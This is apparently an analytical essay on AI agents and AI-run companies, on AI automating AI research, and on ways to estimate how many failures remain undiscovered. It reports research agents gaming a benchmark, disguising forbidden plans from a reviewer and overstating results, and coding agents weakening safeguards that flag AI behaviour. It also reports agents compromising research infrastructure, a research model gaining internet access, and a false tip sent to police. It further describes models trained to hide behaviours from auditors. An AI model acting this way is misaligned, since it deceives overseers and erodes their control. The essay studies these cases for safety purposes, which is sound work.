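Software isn't a legal person in the United States, so it can't own a shop or sign a lease. Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and names Luna as its owner, but Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, as blooloop's *Andon Market* reports.

A uniform law from 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two programs form a binding contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. Anthropic therefore went too far when it wrote after its marketplace trial that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". It is much less clear who should bear the loss when an agent agrees to something its owner would never have wanted.

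The simplest way to let software run a company is to keep a nominal human owner who agrees to follow the software's decisions. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to remove the human owner. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, or owner, writes an operating agreement that makes the company act on a program's decisions, and then resigns. The company remains a legal person, able to own property and sign contracts, and the program controls it. In another version, two LLCs own each other, so each has a member but neither has a human owner.

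Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that legislators never meant to allow memberless companies and that courts would probably refuse to read the law that way.

Laws written for blockchain organisations don't go as far. Wyoming has let software help manage an LLC since 2021, but the company still needs members, and the state's 2024 law for non-profit blockchain organisations requires at least 100. A foundation company in the Cayman Islands doesn't need members, but people still have to supervise it.

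The main objection to ownerless companies is that nobody would have much reason to keep them within the law. Fines have little effect when a company's money belongs to no one, and a program can't go to prison. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in 2018 that such companies would appeal to criminals and that states competing for company registrations would be slow to ban them. Ownerless companies would also interrupt iterative discovery. Andon's staff can see Mona's orders and change its instructions, but a company without people might keep running on a faulty model for years after its developer released a fix.

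Recent legal changes have both helped and hindered AI-run companies that have no owners. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report who ultimately owns or controls them, which made an ownerless company easier to hide, although banks still ask. Idaho and Utah had already passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a company with no members and no money harmed someone there, the obvious party left to sue would be the model's developer.

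## AI systems that do AI research

An agent that does AI research produces new models, tools and tests, and its mistakes can end up in the next model. A new model soon replaces the old one in most settings, and a new tool can allow models to be deployed in settings that didn't exist before, so AI-run research can make unfamiliar situations appear faster. It can also reveal failures faster, because some of the tests it produces check for them.

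### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results and communicating them. OpenAI's researchers used coding agents more in every phase between January and August, though high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the daily figure was $2,400, which fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

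Hours and dollars don't measure how much the agents get done. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, subtitled "The jagged frontier", that estimated how often they finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task mattered even more. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

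An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks still needs people involved nearly everywhere. If a project consists of five such tasks, and success at one doesn't affect the others, the agent will complete all five without help only about 2% of the time.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures ability more directly. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks whose answers a computer can check.

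Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique. One technique is a narrow test of invention, but the overstatement is still worrying because a lab that relies on its agents' reports could wrongly believe that an agent has repaired a failure.

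### Has AI made the labs faster?

AI companies differ on whether their AI progress is speeding up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

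At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, though people often use the term for AI building its successors without human involvement. Help from AI could speed up releases without making the index rise faster, so his claim and the October figures may both be right, but the figures are better evidence than a remark in an interview.

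METR, whose researchers had unusually deep access, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty for this speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion about the cause.

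Doubling the pace takes much more than twice the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and in Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

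rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, four times the labour makes methods improve twice as fast, and nine times the labour makes them improve three times as fast. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra estimates that about ten times the labour is currently required, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

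This is compatible with Epoch's result, since writing code and fixing broken experiments take up much of a researcher's time, and a lab can greatly speed up both while people still supply the ideas. Whether the pace will keep rising is less clear. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the speed-up later.

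### What faster turnover does to testing

Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). A company that used AI in 200 settings and adopted all four models would have had 800 new combinations of model and setting to test in about five weeks instead of a year. But the models trade off speed and depth differently, so most companies would choose one or two.

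Fast turnover also leaves less time to notice rare failures. Suppose a model fails in one of every 100,000 runs, and a company makes 10,000 runs a day. Over 90 days, the company should expect nine failures and will almost certainly see at least one. If it replaces the model after nine days, it should expect 0.9 failures and has a 41% chance of seeing none. Waymo's freeway trouble took about five months to appear, and many companies would have replaced a language model by then.

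This matters less if the new model has the same weakness as the old one, because evidence then builds up from one model to the next, and ten periods of nine days are as informative as one of 90. If each model has its own weaknesses, testers have to start again every time. Replacing a model also permanently removes some failures, including some that nobody noticed.

The need to reassess a familiar setting is clearest when a new model can do something earlier models couldn't. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved it to more secure research environments. The old environments had not changed, but they might not have been secure enough for a model with those abilities.

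That restriction did little to slow research overall. In the training work OpenAI analysed, it allotted 59% less computing power to Astra-class models the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the difference. Wider restrictions had more effect. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. So failures can slow the production of new models, at least when they are serious and detected.

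### AI that looks for failures

In automated auditing, one model tests another. With Petri, a widely used auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher describes a suspicion, for example that a model lies when the truth would get it shut down. An auditor model then invents situations, plays the user over several turns, and makes up the results of the target model's tool calls. It can do this thousands of times overnight without supervision.

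*ANCHOR* (2026) concerns tests in which an auditor has to play a malicious user who wants help causing a catastrophe. Existing auditors either refuse the role or fail to get the target to do anything harmful, which makes the target look safer than it is.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI investigator finds problems that a model hides. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked directly. The investigator's most useful tools were other models that wrote many varied prompts for the target. Its success depended greatly on how the target was trained. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made detection harder still. Failures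 that arise by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find than either. People also chose the 14 behaviours, so the results can't show whether the investigator would find a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

Finding new kinds of failure often begins with inventing a new test, and AI is still poor at this. METR had models design new evaluations, but its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people and agents creating benchmarks together and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The same paper introduced HackBench, which tests whether research agents can find reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing what the task intended. The agents were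 not good enough at finding them. AI tools that search for software bugs have an easier job, because a working attack proves that a bug is real.

### AI that repairs failures people already know

AI does much better once a test exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, leaking private information and flattering users by agreeing with them.

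For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier work, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the copy trained the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. The copies then shared their findings and started again. A method had to improve several benchmarks at once without making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

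The best methods reduced all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. The methods also helped in nearly all the Petri audits. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, since agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find a fix that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had published research on these failures. The agents passed the best human idea in 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a lab could afford many more attempts from agents. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

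In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a Petri audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. If this works in general, each model could do much of the repair work on its successor, and repairs might keep up even if models are replaced more quickly.

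The main obstacle is that the agents need a benchmark to improve on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have none, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Slow failures are also a problem, because an agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs in 48 hours but gets only one attempt at a failure that takes two days of work to appear. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

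### How the research agents cheated

Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the record of every attempt and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

| What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Submitted an unchanged method again, hoping that random variation would raise its score | 26 |
| Built training data that imitated the benchmark | 10 |
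| Disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer | 8 |

Only the resubmissions ever succeeded. One ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, using a method that already worked. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

The true rate could be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases. It may have the same blind spots in both roles, as the agents in Anthropic's office shop seemed to. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying very hard to escape detection. A benchmark gives a number that people can check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the danger is greater in research that people struggle to judge, because an agent's errors can then pass unnoticed.

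Outside such an experiment, research agents may be able to change the checks on their own work. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports. A coding agent in an AI lab may be working on the software that monitors it, which an email assistant can seldom access. If nobody notices that an agent has weakened a safeguard, the lab will detect fewer failures and may think its models have improved.

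### Which effect is larger?

The evidence so far suggests that AI speeds up producing models and fixing known failures more than it speeds up finding unknown ones. But this evidence comes from different labs and tests, and nobody has measured the effects together.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They recommend that companies compare how far AI has automated safety research and capabilities research, count the times AI systems subvert the research process, and check afterwards how many errors human reviewers missed. They are particularly concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow it by doing some of the reviewing.

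EconoTimes reports that the work OpenAI classified as safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly in response to a security incident in July. This figure measures effort, and a lab could increase its effort that much without finding more failures, so the growth alone doesn't settle whether the range of deployment settings will stop expanding.

A simple formula shows what else labs would need to record. If conditions are fairly steady,

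undiscovered failure classes = new classes per year × average years before discovery

Suppose a lab releases four models a year, each model brings three new failure classes, and each class stays undiscovered for six months on average. An average of 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 classes are undiscovered at any time. If automated AI research doubles the number of releases, new classes appear twice as fast, and testers must cut the average discovery time to three months to keep the total at six. Cutting it to two months would lower the total to four.

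The number of new classes of failure per release might not stay at three. Eight small updates could cause no more new failures than four large ones, so labs should also record how much each model's abilities changed. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast suggests that the extra releases don't just split the same progress into smaller updates.

Time to discovery is harder to measure, because a failure that nobody has found has no discovery date. Every known failure in a month-old model was found within a month, so testers will always look fast on recent models. Labs could partly solve this by planting flaws in a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and timing how long human and AI testers take to find them on the same budget. Labs would also need to log the failures that users discover after both groups have finished, because planted flaws can only be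 of kinds that somebody has already imagined.

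## Reasons the range might level off

Many arguments that AI will run out of new settings support only a weaker conclusion: that growth will pause, that some settings will stay closed for good, or that growth will slow. To see how much these conclusions differ, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of setting today and the number grows by 20% a year.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2,488 | 6,192 |
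| Growth stops for one year, then resumes | 2,074 | 5,160 |
| A permanent ban closes 30% of all settings | 1,742 | 4,334 |
| Growth falls to 10% a year | 1,611 | 2,594 |

The ban sets the range back by only about two years, because the other 70% keeps expanding. The delay would be longer if the closed settings would have led to others. Of the three, slower growth makes the biggest difference over ten years, but none amounts to saturation, which requires growth to fall to almost nothing.

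### One interface for everything

Developers first connected models to the world through chat, then through single-purpose tools, and then through the screen, keyboard and mouse of an ordinary computer. Office work probably needs no further kind of connection, since an agent that can operate any computer can use any program made for people. Once a robot with a roughly human body can also use stairs and door handles, there may be no important kind of connection left to invent. General-purpose tools already made up half of the downloads in Stein's data. New connections have also brought new failure classes, such as the one Microsoft added for agents that read hostile instructions off a screen, so people might discover new classes more slowly once connections stop changing.

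But a single interface can lead to very different settings. An agent fills in a web form in much the same way to book a table as to report a crime. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and similar cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police site required no new kind of connection, but a false statement there can do more serious harm than a mistaken table booking.

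It also isn't clear that few interfaces or robot bodies are left to add. Agents can already use shops designed for people, but *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) reports that Walmart is building an "Agent Gateway" for them. A humanoid robot is a poor choice for inspecting a pipe or operating inside a patient.

### A finite list of human work

O*NET lists nearly 19,000 tasks, and each one that AI takes over leaves one fewer to take over. New human work appears slowly. Studies of job titles by Autor and colleagues suggest that the new jobs of each decade eventually employ just under 4% of workers. If tasks change at a similar rate, which is a guess, a list of 19,000 would gain about 70 tasks a year. So even if human work never stops changing, AI could eventually take over all the existing tasks and then each new one as it appears. The range of tasks would then nearly level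 off, growing by less than half a percent a year.

This assumes that AI will do only the kinds of work that people do. People leave a lot of work undone because it isn't worth the time or money. For example, checking the price of everything in a weekly shop at six supermarkets might save $3 and take an hour, so hardly anyone does it, but an agent might do it for a few cents. Other work needs more workers, or more constant attention, than any human team could provide. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants "billions of Muses in a network", meaning copies of Meta's personal agent that work together for people and businesses, which is unlike any human occupation.

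Some of this extra work would be old work done more often. Comparing prices is an old task, and doing it a million times a day doesn't by itself create a new setting. It might if shops responded by showing agents different prices, because the agents would then have to deal with sellers trying to outwit them.

### Owners who refuse entry

The owner of a website or building can try to keep agents out. If enough owners kept them out permanently, the range would stop growing even while models improved. Shopping is a good test because the two largest US retailers have made opposite choices.

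Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, 12 days after its launch on 8 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Meta had refused a request to leave Amazon out of Muse. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. Amazon argues that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI while promoting its own shopping tools, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

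Walmart announced on 21 October that it would let outside AI agents shop for its customers. Customers give each agent its own profile within their account, which Walmart compares to adding an authorised user to a credit card. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), customers can approve every order or cap the agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and the agent never sees their card details. An order over $200 would therefore need the customer's approval.

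Home Depot plans to admit agents that identify both themselves and their customer, and is discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that the e-commerce company Shopify welcomed Muse in the same month that Amazon banned it. Meta has since announced partnerships with Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify, according to Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026). Mousicos (2026) reported in *Agentic AI* that people have also had trouble using agents on the websites of Delta, Yelp, eBay and Pizza Hut. Such trouble doesn't always mean that a site is deliberately blocking agents, because many sites have long had defences against bots, and an agent can also fail because it misreads a page.

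Amazon's refusal looks more like a bargaining position than a permanent one. Advertising brought the company $68.6 billion in 2025, and an agent that goes straight to a product may bypass the advertisements. By late November, Amazon and Meta were discussing how to handle advertising and search results if Amazon let Muse in, though the talks may fail. Herrera reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had not ruled out admitting outside agents if they offered a "fair exchange of value".

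Letting agents in on the owner's terms can also create new settings. Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them, according to *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026). If Muse usually accepts the first offer it receives, as Bansal and colleagues found older models did, Walmart could largely decide what people buy by deciding which product comes first. An agent that has to navigate a shop's public website would face a different problem, and one that hides its identity to get past a block would face a third.

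### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district court issued an injunction that would have kept Comet out of the store. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

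The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which penalises accessing a computer without authorisation. The court held that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion at length. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the injunction, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

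The ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter websites, because the judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in hacking law and to the facts of this case. They wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has turned to those terms, and according to Constantin, both its revised complaint against Perplexity and its block on Muse rely on contract law.

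In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees problems whichever side wins. If contracts can bar agents from any site, people could face legal claims for sending an assistant to a site without reading its terms. But if contracts can't do this, site owners lose a way to keep out visitors they have clearly refused, some of them hostile. Goldman also thinks the ruling gives courts a reason to examine how much an agent's maker does to help the user. A maker whose agent decides for itself when and where to shop might therefore lose a similar case.

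### Insurance

A company that is free to use an agent anywhere could still decide that it can't afford the agent's mistakes. Liability insurance often makes such risks bearable, but US insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick says the exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury. Carrier Management (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use this and two related exclusions. Another law firm, Lathrop GPM, says some insurers have "absolute" exclusions, which remove cover entirely if AI is involved.

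If every policy had exclusions like these, a small firm that could not survive one large lawsuit would have good reason to keep AI away from customers and machinery. But the standard wording is optional, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using it until policies came up for renewal.

The standard exclusion also has less effect than it seems to, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and damage and usually don't cover purely financial losses. Even without the exclusion, they would not have paid for the 3,000 rubber gloves that the Stockholm café's agent ordered. The exclusion matters more when a robot hurts someone or a chatbot defames someone.

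Fenwick compares the change to the history of cyber insurance. Insurers first excluded computer attacks from ordinary policies and later sold separate policies for them. If they do the same with AI, they would charge for the cover and attach conditions, for example that a person must approve payments above a certain amount. That would slow the growth of the range and push companies towards settings where somebody checks what the AI does.

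### Law, power and computing

Laws can close a setting to AI for as long as they remain in force. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses, such as inferring workers' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. These bans are narrow compared with everything else people can do with AI.

Most AI laws set conditions on uses of AI rather than banning them. The AI Act classes uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk and requires developers to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can still enter these fields after the rules apply, but it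 will cost more.

Shortages of electricity and chips could limit AI in every setting at once. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. It expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to hold back growth. Even so, electricity use would roughly double in five years, and each unit of electricity will probably support more AI work as chips and models become more efficient.

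A shortage of computing power would reduce the number of settings less than it reduced use. Under Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.5, halving the number of uses would reduce the number of settings by only 29%. The effect could be larger if high prices made companies drop their experiments first, since new settings usually start as experiments. But trying out a new setting may take one agent only an afternoon.

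### Slow adoption where errors are costly

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will spread slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, and people adopting those products, and argues that adoption can go no faster than people and organisations can change. For example, factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, not just replace a steam engine with an electric motor.

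Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the problem first. A hospital with this experience will want a long trial before it trusts the next tool.

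The data on shopping agents partly fit this view. People adopted Muse quickly, and more than 10 million in the US and Canada had set it up by October. But Mousicos cites figures from the security company HUMAN showing that 84% of agent requests went to product and search pages, which suggests that people use agents more for looking than for buying. This evidence is weak, since even a successful purchase involves looking at many pages. Jassy has also said that few customers buy through outside agents, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

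Most shops aren't ready either. PYMNTS found that only 15% of merchants had product data that agents could read. Forecasts of how fast this will change are too far apart to be much help. Herrera cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that agents will account for $190–385 billion of US online spending in 2030. International Business Times cites a McKinsey figure of $900 billion to $1 trillion for US retail.

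The danger of errors delayed driverless cars for over a decade but did not keep them off the roads. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the general public in 2020. Medicine may be starting to open up to AI too. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic can renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

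Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that serious errors slow adoption, but this gives little reason to expect the range to stop growing. Slower growth would still help with safety, because if new settings arrived half as fast, testers could spend twice as long on each one.

### Products withdrawn and access cut off

Some companies have already pulled back from settings where they had deployed AI. In 2024, McDonald's ended a trial with IBM in which AI took orders at more than 100 drive-throughs. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, a little over a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In March 2026, OpenAI moved away from taking payments inside ChatGPT and let shops use their own checkouts.

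The first two retreats did not shrink the range, because other restaurant chains kept using AI to take orders and Waymo expanded in San Francisco after Cruise left. OpenAI's change did alter a setting, since the shop took back control of the payment, but other companies are still building agents that pay. However, nobody keeps a full count of withdrawals, and companies tend to publicise launches more than closures, so the range may be growing more slowly than it appears from announcements.

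In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut off some of their own models from the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The rule that OpenAI described afterwards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is closer to a permanent boundary, because frontier training now runs without live internet access and the company has set no date for restoring it. Anthropic announced on 9 October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, following incidents such as the false tip to the police. That suspension could turn out to be temporary or permanent.

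These restrictions apply to training and testing inside the two companies, and customers' agents can still use the internet. Twelve days after its announcement, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, an agent that works in the background across a person's apps and can buy things online with their approval. Anthropic had good reason to stop its tests from affecting strangers' websites, but its evaluators now have to rely on imitations of the internet. These contain only what somebody thought to include, so customers may be the first to discover some failures that depend on the real internet.

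## Estimating how many failures remain undiscovered

Whether a model is ready for release depends largely on the failures its developers haven't found. Nobody can count these directly, but it is possible to work out how their number should change over time and to estimate statistically how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind.

### A stock of hidden failures

The number of undiscovered failure classes behaves a bit like the water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. New settings and new models add classes, while testers and users remove them by finding them, if developers then repair each one promptly. Let U be the number of hidden classes, λ the number that appear each month, and δ the fraction of hidden ones that people find each month. Then U changes at the rate

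dU/dt = λ − δU

U stops changing when it reaches λ/δ. This matches the earlier formula of new classes multiplied by the average time before discovery, since that time is 1/δ. If 20 new classes appear each month and people find 10% of the hidden ones, the number hidden settles at 200. If no more classes appeared, people would find half of the 200 in about seven months and half of the rest in the next seven. If the inflow doubled, the number hidden would rise towards 400, reaching about 300 after seven months, so a burst of new settings could take more than a year to have its full effect.

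The number of failures discovered each month is a poor guide to the number still hidden. In this example, people find 20 classes of failure a month. If they found only 1% of the hidden classes each month, the number hidden would settle at 2,000, ten times as many as in the example, but they would still find 20 a month.

If new failure classes keep appearing at a growing rate, the number of undiscovered classes never levels off. In the earlier Heaps' law example, where total use quadrupled every year, the rate at which new kinds of setting appeared doubled each year. If the rate of new failure classes also doubled each year, so would the number of undiscovered classes, and people would find only about 63 classes for every 100 that appeared.

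### Repairs that cause new failures

Suppose each repair creates r new failure classes on average. The equation becomes

dU/dt = λ − (1 − r)δU

and the stock settles at λ/((1 − r)δ), as long as r is below 1.

| New classes per repair | Hidden classes in the long run | Time to halve the stock if no other new classes appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 7 months |
| 0.2 | 250 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 400 | 14 months |
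| 0.9 | 2,000 | Nearly 6 years |
| 1 | No limit (20 more each month) | Never |

If r is above 1, the number of undiscovered failures grows even if nobody uses AI in a new setting, and finding failures faster makes it grow faster. Nobody seems to have measured r for AI models. It probably isn't zero, since Waymo's school-bus failure came from a change meant to improve the software.

### Failures that are hard to find

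The model's least realistic assumption is that every hidden class is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 18 of each month's 20 new classes are easy to find and two are hard, and that each month people find 20% of the hidden easy classes but only 1% of the hidden hard ones. The stock then settles at 90 easy classes and 200 hard ones, even though only a tenth of new classes are hard.

If the inflow stops for a year, monthly discoveries fall by 83%, from 20 to 3.4, but the hidden stock falls by only 36%, from 290 to about 186, because nearly all the hard classes are still there. Testers who judge their progress by the discovery rate could easily believe they were almost finished.

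Some classes of failure may be nearly impossible to find. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deception often depends on finding a model's intent in its written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. Classes that nobody can detect have a δ of zero, so they would accumulate.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The stock model needs values for λ and δ, and nobody can observe either directly. The Good–Turing estimate answers a narrower question using only a record of past incidents. It estimates the chance that the next incident belongs to a class nobody has seen:

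chance of a new class ≈ classes seen exactly once / total incidents

If a company has logged 10,000 incidents and 40 classes appear in the log only once, the chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%.

This works because the next incident is about as likely to reveal a new class as the last one was, provided the incidents arrive in no particular order. In the log, 40 of the 10,000 incidents are the only ones of their class, and any of them would have revealed a new class if it had come last. The chance that the next incident will reveal one is therefore about 40 in 10,000.

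Alan Turing devised the method while working to break the German Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

The estimate is often accurate, but the mathematical guarantees for it are weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the estimate to language models, quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the classes are. With 10,000 incidents and 95% confidence, the true chance is guaranteed only to be within about five percentage points of the estimate. Getting within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 26 million incidents. A standard approximation gives a much narrower range, roughly 0.2% to 0.6% if another 15 classes appeared exactly twice.

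A 0.4% chance could come from 40 hidden classes that each cause one incident in 10,000, or from 4,000 that each cause one in a million. Ecologists often estimate the number of hidden classes with a formula by Anne Chao, which divides the square of the number of classes seen once by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 40²/(2 × 15), or about 53 hidden classes. This is best read as a minimum, because extremely rare classes almost never appear in the log. Another approach uses the overlap between two separate searches.

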